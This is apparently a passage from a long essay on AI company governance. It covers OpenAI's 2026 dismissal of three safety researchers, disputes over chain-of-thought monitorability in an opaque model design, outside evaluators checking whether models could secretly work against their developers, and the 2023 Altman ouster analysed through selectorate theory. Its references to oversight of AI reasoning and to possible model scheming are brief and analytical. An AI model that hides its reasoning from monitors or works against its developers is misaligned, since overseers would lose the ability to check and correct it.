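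These examples don't show whether safety or capability staff are easier to frighten, partly because the people who speak publicly are the ones the threat failed to silence. Capability staff can also have strong views about safety. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The threat probably weighs more on staff who have poor outside options and whose absence wouldn't delay a launch, and this probably describes more safety staff than capability staff.

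### Loyalty to the mission

Many employees comply with safety decisions because they agree with them. An engineer who thinks that a training run could cause a catastrophe won't mind halting it, so c is close to zero and the company needs no premium to secure his compliance. He will also do things that the threat of dismissal can't make him do, such as reporting a related run that the executive forgot to include.

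Loyalty to the mission, as staff understand it, can also lead them to resist a chief executive's order to halt. Coxon said that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will behave responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. This is a departing critic's description of his former colleagues. If it is accurate, they might accept a short halt to repair a safeguard but resist one long enough to let a less careful rival take the lead.

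The no-shirking condition shows how much an executive can gain by explaining a halt, as Barnard advised. Suppose she persuades the engineer that the delay is worthwhile, which lowers his cost of complying from $100,000 a year to $20,000. At a detection rate of 0.05, the premium needed falls from $500,000 to $100,000. Quadrupling the detection rate without persuading him would lower it only to $200,000.

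## Dismissals and reassignments on record

A dismissal deters an employee's colleagues only if they can tell what led to it. In the public cases at frontier developers, they often can't, because the company and the employee give different reasons. The employee typically cites a dispute over safety or ethics, while the company cites something else, such as the employee's handling of confidential information.

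### OpenAI's three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three describe their work at the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes before it answers. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. At OpenAI he tested models' alignment and helped with the same investigation. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work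 on safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development until safety work catches up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that took up the idea.

Before the dismissals, Balesni and Korbak had argued inside the company about how much it should show METR and how it should design its models. The design question concerned Astra. A conventional language model passes information forward through a stack of layers and then writes a token, or short piece of text. According to Understanding AI, Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers twice before it writes a token. This seems to make a model more capable for its size, but it may leave less written reasoning for people to check.

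OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in Astra. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of computation in Astra was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply addresses worries about Astra better than worries about its successors, which could reuse their layers many more times.

Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to talk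 to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Greenblatt also worked on the METR investigation, as a contractor METR hired to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

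On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

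The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR and told him he had used unsanctioned channels. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said the company's only reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

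OpenAI's replies leave the reasons less clear. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI later described "a pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

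Korbak and colleagues published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They thought the rumour rested on a mistaken assumption and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

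They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader had told staff the day before that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that he believed the three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

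### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had an understandable reason to investigate. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and even Anthropic's agreement with METR, which gives METR's staff "employee-like access", excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages also make it hard for an employer to check what an employee told an outsider. Korbak replied that technology workers treat disappearing messages as a basic security precaution. That may well be true, but they still leave less evidence for either side.

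OpenAI hasn't said what confidential information anyone disclosed. It may be protecting the researchers' privacy or preparing for a lawsuit, but outsiders can't assess the accusation without those details. Wang's case is especially puzzling. If the company didn't object to her access, it must have objected to how she used it or to some other conduct, and it hasn't publicly said which.

The timing is weak evidence either way. The three had been raising their concerns for months, and Korbak had publicly criticised OpenAI while he worked there, so criticism alone evidently did not lead to immediate dismissal. But the dispute over monitoring became much more sensitive once it reached the press.

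An inquiry into leaks can also fall heavily on safety staff even if nobody intends to punish dissent. Investigators looking for a leak to an outside safety researcher will naturally start with employees who talk to such people, and some safety staff at OpenAI did so as part of their jobs. OpenAI was also writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, according to Korbak and colleagues. When rules are changing, an employee might break one in good faith or exploit the confusion.

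Balesni allowed for an explanation that neither side had officially put forward. Part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation, together with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. To choose between these possibilities, an outsider would need the policies as they stood in September, the messages OpenAI objected to, and some idea of how the company treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders. In January 2026, OpenAI published a policy protecting employees who raise safety issues (OpenAI, 2026). The policy can't settle the matter, because both sides agree that raising concerns should be safe but disagree about whether the three lost their jobs for doing it.

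### What happened to outside access

Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it didn't. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests.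 Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

These arrangements give outsiders much more access than they had a year earlier, but less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised independent evaluators in September. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Balesni said that during his last week he heard auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's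 promise.

The rules for conversations matter most for an employee who wants to warn someone. If she contacts Apollo's team and isn't on OpenAI's approved list, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but OpenAI then learns whom they want to see. An employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs, two of them apparently over contact with outsiders, may decide to say nothing. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was happening.

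thezvi observes that none of the agreements has an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and thinks that this should be an embedded evaluator's main job. Such an assessor could have been useful in the researchers' own dispute, by checking, for instance, whether OpenAI applied its rules on outside communication to everyone.

The decision about model design has changed less. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI". That statement is welcome, but it sets no limit on how opaque a model may become, so it doesn't bind anyone who designs the next one.

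At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Documents from the lawsuit might show how managers treated internal warnings. As of late November, the three researchers do not appear to have sued.

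### Earlier dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Google and Timnit Gebru parted in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google refused and told her it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standards for publication.

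Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. The paper Google had tried to stop appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, after Google had lost both leaders of the team that had examined its products critically.

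OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, while Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier.

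Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He believed he was really fired for a memo warning the board about weak security at OpenAI. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed his description of its security. It is unclear whether his memo changed anything. thezvi points out that this case differs from the dismissals of 2026 because Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. This made the company look worse, and might have taught it to say less the next time.

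Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all regarded some contact with outside researchers as a normal part of their work. Researchers often ask outsiders for comments, so many of them could probably be found to have breached a confidentiality policy if it were read strictly. Managers who usually overlook such breaches can choose when to enforce the policy. A dismissal can therefore be based on a real breach and still be a response to criticism. Evidence that an employee broke the policy and had criticised the company doesn't, on its own, establish why he was dismissed.

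In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company still intended to go ahead with the plan when her dismissal became public.

### The superalignment team's computing power

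A company can also weaken a safety team without dismissing its members. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would get 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because the amount of computing power was fixed. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and so owed the team 20 units over the four years. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, the pledge would be only 2% of it. Rising demand for computing power made every unit more valuable to other teams, but the company's growth should have made a fixed promise easier to keep.

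Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI broke its promise of computing power as staff and priorities changed after the failed attempt to remove Altman, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such criticism when he left and said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial, Fortune (2024) reported.

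OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved some of its members to other teams. When CNBC asked for comment, the company pointed to a post in which Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and OpenAI had more to do, according to NBC Los Angeles. Altman and Greg Brockman added that working out how to make a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", in a reply quoted by Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Neither response explained what had happened to the 20%. Those teams may have continued some of the research, but nobody could claim the computing power on behalf of superalignment any longer.

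### The dispute over exit agreements

The resignations drew attention to the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company required many of them to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity. The threat of losing equity could silence people OpenAI could no longer dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

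Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He could have signed them without studying every clause, but his signature made it harder to believe that he had not known.

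OpenAI dropped the provision and wrote to former employees to release them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Several former employees confirmed receiving the release. People with mutual agreements might still be unable to criticise OpenAI, and perhaps unable to say why, so the public record is probably still incomplete. But the reversal shows that publicity can force a company to give up a power over its staff within weeks, at least when the power is hard to defend and the company loses little by giving it up.

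### Reassigned leaders and reorganised teams

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who led its Preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning. The team tested models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that Madry would continue to work on safety, and Altman said that two other leaders were taking over the team as part of an effort to unify the company's safety work. Madry doesn't seem to have objected publicly, and the move isn't publicly known to be connected to a disputed safety decision. It could effectively have been a promotion, since reasoning models became central to OpenAI's business within months.

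OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to superalignment but admits to imperfect knowledge of the company's internal politics. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that he had left by late summer, as had Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Any of these departures could be ordinary turnover.

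Accounts of what happened to the Preparedness team in July 2026 conflict. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team's work among existing teams, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

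Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate areas of risk, and they differ mainly on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Who reports to whom matters more than the name. If the people testing for hacking ability and biological risk all answer to Jain, she can compare their results and take a worrying pattern to the Safety Advisory Group. But if they depend on the managers of the teams they work in for pay and computing power, a manager eager to launch may have more influence over them than she does. OpenAI's statement gives some reassurance that they answer to Jain, but it does not address who controls their pay and computing power. Neither account identifies a launch or other safety decision that the change was meant to affect.

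Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out. The company then dissolves their team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's explanation for disbanding its superalignment team fits this description. But to tell whether a reorganisation weakened safety, an outsider would need to compare the tests, staff and computing power before and after. Reassignment can also strengthen safety, as when Anthropic moved staff to security work.

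### Capability staff who break safety rules

A developer could use the same powers to enforce a halt against people who want to continue, but none of the cases above is an example. Izmailov worked on reasoning, but OpenAI accused him of leaking information, not of breaching a limit on training or release.

These cases can't show how often developers discipline capability staff for breaking safety rules. Many became public because the employee spoke out, but an engineer who ignored a halt has little to gain from telling a journalist, especially if he hopes another developer will hire him. His employer may also prefer silence, because an announcement would reveal that someone had got around its controls. It could also give him a warning, a smaller bonus or a transfer, which outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

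Staff may also have had few chances to break such a rule. Before 2026 few developers had publicly announced a halt to training, so engineers had few such orders to defy. An absence of punishments could mean that staff obeyed, that managers granted exemptions, or that nobody noticed the breaches. Developers could make the record less one-sided without naming anyone if they published how many employees they disciplined each year for breaching safety rules and how many for mishandling information. They could give separate figures for safety and capability staff.

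## Winning coalitions: whose support a chief executive needs

A chief executive can discipline one engineer who defies an order to halt, but she may lose her own job if several hundred engineers object together. Rulers face the same difficulty because they depend on some of the people they command. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a general theory of this dependence, called selectorate theory, and gave their fullest account of it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

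### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who leads, or could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. The theory uses S for the size of the selectorate and W for the number of supporters the leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might include every party member, and the winning coalition only a few dozen generals and officials. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules.

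The leader has a budget and wants to stay in office. She can buy public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everyone. She can also give private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, to chosen supporters. She can use whatever is left as she likes.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), which sets out the same model, uses an example to show why W matters. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are equally attractive. Her choice does not depend on how many people outside the coalition would benefit.

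### Why a small coalition can be loyal

A rival can promise the leader's supporters more than she gives them, but they can't rely on him to keep rewarding them once he is in power, because he may then prefer other people. In the model, everyone in the selectorate likes some leaders more than others, and nobody knows who likes the rival most until he takes over. He then rebuilds his coalition from those people, so a supporter who helped him win has only a W/S chance of a place in it.

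Suppose a supporter gets a private benefit worth g every year. If she defects, she expects only gW/S a year from the following year on, so she loses g(1 − W/S) each year. If a dollar next year is worth d dollars to her today, the whole stream of losses is worth

g(1 − W/S)d/(1 − d)

today. We can call this the loyalty premium. It is how much more than the leader the rival must offer her in the first year to win her over. The formula is a rearrangement of the condition Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive for a leader's survival, leaving out personal affinities and taking g as the gap between a supporter's benefits inside and outside the coalition.

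With g = 10 and d = 0.9, the premium is 81 when W/S is 0.1, because a defector would probably lose her place. It falls to 45 when W/S is 0.5, and the formula gives 9 when W/S is 0.9. The last figure only illustrates the direction of the effect, because the model's main case covers coalitions of up to about half the selectorate. Above that size, a leader survives by blocking her rival. If the rival needs 90 of 100 people to take power, the leader needs only 11 to stay with her.

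Loyalty does not necessarily benefit a leader's supporters, because their fear of exclusion lets her pay them less than the rival offers and keep the difference. She can pay patient supporters even less. If d is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the premium at W/S = 0.1 falls from 81 to 9, and the leader must pay more to hold them. An AI researcher who expects the technology to upend the economy within three years, or who plans to leave soon, has a low d and is harder to keep loyal with promises about later years.

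### Removing a chief executive and building her product

At a frontier developer, private goods include new equity grants, promotions and priority access to computing power. A rising share price and a good reputation are more like public goods, though only for people connected with the company. But a chief executive depends on two groups that the theory does not distinguish.

The first group can remove the chief executive, and is usually a majority of the directors, backed by the shareholders. It can be very small, and at Meta it is effectively Mark Zuckerberg himself.

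The second group is the people the chief executive needs to build the product: capability staff, research leaders and the supplier of computing power. They have no vote on who leads, but they can leave or stop cooperating. A few directors can vote her out in an afternoon, while an employee's resignation matters only if he is very hard to replace or many others leave with him. Mass resignation is more destructive than a board vote because it removes much of the organization the directors are supposed to govern.

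OpenAI's board in November 2023 had six members: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The last four removed Altman. They needed all four votes, because Altman and Brockman could have forced a tie with one ally. The removal therefore depended on Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had also helped build the product.

| Group | Could vote to remove Altman | Needed to build the product | What they did in November 2023 |
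|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Voted to remove him, then signed the letter for his return |
| D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner | Yes | No | Voted to remove him |
| Microsoft | No | Yes, for computing power | Offered jobs to Altman and the staff |
| Venture investors | No | For money | Sought his return and considered legal action |
| Most employees | No | Yes | Threatened to leave unless he returned |

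### Five days at OpenAI

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed Brockman from his board seat. Brockman then quit. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but after talks over the weekend they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman to run a new AI research group, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023) reported. It also offered jobs to Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to join.

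On Monday employees sent the board a letter demanding that all the directors resign and reinstate Altman. They said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" for the company's mission and employees, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Their most useful leverage was Microsoft's assurance that it had "positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the letter as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

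Counts of the signatures differ, mainly because the list kept growing. Tech Monitor (2023) gave an early count of 505 of 700 employees. Later reports put the staff at about 770 and the signatures above 700, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) counted at least 725. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, gives the highest figure, 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge. That is 97% of the staff, and even 700 signatures would be 91%.

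The staff had allies outside the company. Venture capitalists were exploring legal measures to force the board to act, and Thrive Capital led investors who wanted Altman back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he would support Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. OpenAI also risked losing researchers and customers to competitors. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and some customers approached Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI collapsed.

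The Irish Times reported that on Monday the directors were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit. They could have defended that risk because they ran a charity and owed their duty to its mission. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, later testified that commercial AI products needed large amounts of computing power, but that this much was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company with no such mission and no nonprofit board above it.

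The board gave way instead. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Selectorate theory helps to explain why Altman returned. In the main version of the model, a leader falls only if she loses her winning coalition *and* a rival assembles one. Some parliaments have a similar rule, the constructive vote of no confidence, under which they can dismiss a government only by choosing another. OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Altman, but they had no successor whom the staff, Microsoft and the investors would accept. Murati, their first choice, signed the staff letter calling for his reinstatement.

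The theory explains the employees' behaviour less well. It predicts loyalty when supporters fear that a new leader will replace them, but Shear needed nearly everyone to stay. The employees had more reason to fear that the company would be worth less without Altman. The model can't represent that fear because it assumes the budget is the same size whoever leads.

### Why the employees signed

Almost everyone with shares had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to Thrive, and his removal put the sale at risk. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

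A hypothetical employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares, and who thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman and 20% without him, would have valued his return at $700,000. Her signature was only one of hundreds, but if it raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth $700 to her. That is reason enough to sign if signing carries no risk, and Microsoft's job offer had left very little. Leaving could still have lost her a lot of money, since a matching salary would not have replaced her shares. She could therefore sincerely want the threat to work and still hope never to have to carry it out.

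Loyalty to Altman probably led some people to sign, but a signature is poor evidence of it. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reported. He had been considering his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government. In 2026 he confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing him of setting executives against one another.

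Murati also signed, and she had similar doubts. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Khaleej Times also reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government reports that she said this about Elon Musk. The phrase shows that she was critical of both men only if Bloomberg Government is right. Either way, two of the most senior signatories wanted to bring back a chief executive they didn't fully trust.

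In their letter, the employees attributed their position to the board's conduct, criticising "the process" of the dismissal and the directors' competence. Toner later testified that the dismissal had "no single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Such a pattern is a serious reason for a board to act, but it is hard to explain to 770 people in a weekend, especially if the evidence came from colleagues who had spoken in confidence. Altman told the same court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Employees who heard neither account in 2023 had little reason to side with the directors.

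The open letter's complaints about the process don't rule out money as a motive. Process was the more respectable complaint, and an employee worried about her shares would have been unlikely to say so publicly.

Peer pressure best explains why the staff became nearly unanimous. Over the weekend, employees pressed Sutskever, a co-founder, to change sides, so they could probably do the same to a junior engineer. Each new signature also made the people who hadn't signed more conspicuous. The list grew from 505 names to more than 700, which fits this account, although some people may have needed time to read the letter.

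The explanations are most plausible in combination. Money and fear for the company could have produced a large majority, the board's poor explanation left it with few defenders, and peer pressure brought in many of the rest. This is a judgement about plausibility, because nobody has published data matching signatures with shareholdings or signing times. The trial didn't settle whether the directors had been right, because the case was about Musk's claims. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal.

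Whatever their motives, the employees were defending a chief executive who had promised them growth, so the letter is weaker evidence of whether they would support one who reduced growth.

### Staff and suppliers with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds a general argument around the financial motive, starting with a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. A shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who want to avoid a takeover then adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

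OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent it by giving ordinary shareholders less power over their boards. The Harvard chapter argues that the bigger risk comes from employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders" and to whom both companies gave large stakes in future profits. Employees and suppliers with equity have the same interest in profit as a venture capitalist, who can sell his shares or sue, but they can also withhold work or technology the company can't operate without. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers.

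In November 2023, some outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The chapter suggests that this turned staff against the board, whose members were far from the staff's daily work and may not have foreseen their reaction. The chapter presents this account as speculation, and the signatures of Sutskever and Murati are a reason for caution because both had many motives besides profit.

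Equity also doesn't make everyone favour speed. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the 2026 petition on pacing presumably included many shareholders. A serious accident could destroy the value of their shares, so even a purely selfish shareholder should want some precautions. But he will want fewer than the public would, because he can lose no more than his investment, while the harm to everyone else might be much greater.

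The chapter suggests tying equity to safety goals through performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on results. An engineer might receive 1,000 shares if the company avoids a serious accident and 700 if it doesn't. A board that has already drifted from its mission would be a bad judge of safety, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. It also notes that some dangers might appear only long after the shares have vested. The scheme could also discourage reporting, because at $83 a share the engineer would receive $24,900 more if an accident went unreported.

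Another proposal is to pay staff in cash raised through unusual debt. With one kind of bond, the company wouldn't have to repay investors if it met its social goals. With another, cheap debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everybody else's holding, so employees with shares would lose money by pushing the company away from its mission. According to the chapter, such debt probably wouldn't attract enough investors, and Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are a further reason for doubt.

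Replacing equity with salaries would make staff less likely to oppose a short halt, but not a long one. Salaried staff gain less from a successful launch and, according to the chapter, are likely to prefer a stable company to a risky one. They would lose little from a halt of a few weeks, but one long enough to threaten layoffs would frighten them as much as anyone else.

### Loyal subordinates and competent ones

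An executive who fears a revolt might try to fill the important posts with people who would never join one. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed the trade-off this creates between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler chooses a vizier, or chief minister, whom an enemy may try to recruit for a coup. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy is strong enough to win. This makes him useful to the ruler but also dangerous, because he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A weak ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier.

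Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent deputy's work is worth 100 to a chief executive and a mediocre deputy's is worth 60, but only if she stays in office. With the mediocre deputy she has a 95% chance of staying, so he is worth 57 to her. Her chance with the competent deputy depends on how secure her position is. If it is 80%, he is worth 80 and she should appoint him. If it is only 50%, he is worth 50 and she does better with the mediocre one.

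One of the two economists calls their paper a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) extends the model by letting the subordinate choose how loyal to be. A subordinate who could get an equally good job after the dictator fell would have little reason to protect him. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on another extension, in which the subordinate can try to take the top job himself.

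Sutskever resembles the competent vizier. His knowledge made him valuable to Altman, and his board seat gave the other directors the vote they needed. But he misjudged whether the removal would succeed, or at least what would follow it, and a competent vizier in the model is good at judging this. Murati fits less well, because the board made her chief executive and within days she was asking for Altman's return.

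Frontier developers need very capable people to train their models, because a rival would otherwise soon overtake them. Mediocrity in other posts does less harm in the short run. A head of safety who misses dangers may look as successful as one who had none to find, and she causes fewer delays than one who finds them. An insecure chief executive who wants loyal people around her may therefore be tempted to put them in safety posts. No public evidence establishes that a developer has done this deliberately, but the temptation is a reason to ask who appoints safety leaders and whether the chief executive alone can remove them.

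A safety leader who is loyal to the chief executive can still be a good one. If the chief executive wants to halt a training run and the research leaders don't, she needs someone who will tell her honestly about the danger and then support her against them. Egorov and Sonin's model covers loyalty to the ruler but not loyalty to a mission, which could lead the same person to support one of the chief executive's decisions and oppose the next.

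### How far the theory applies

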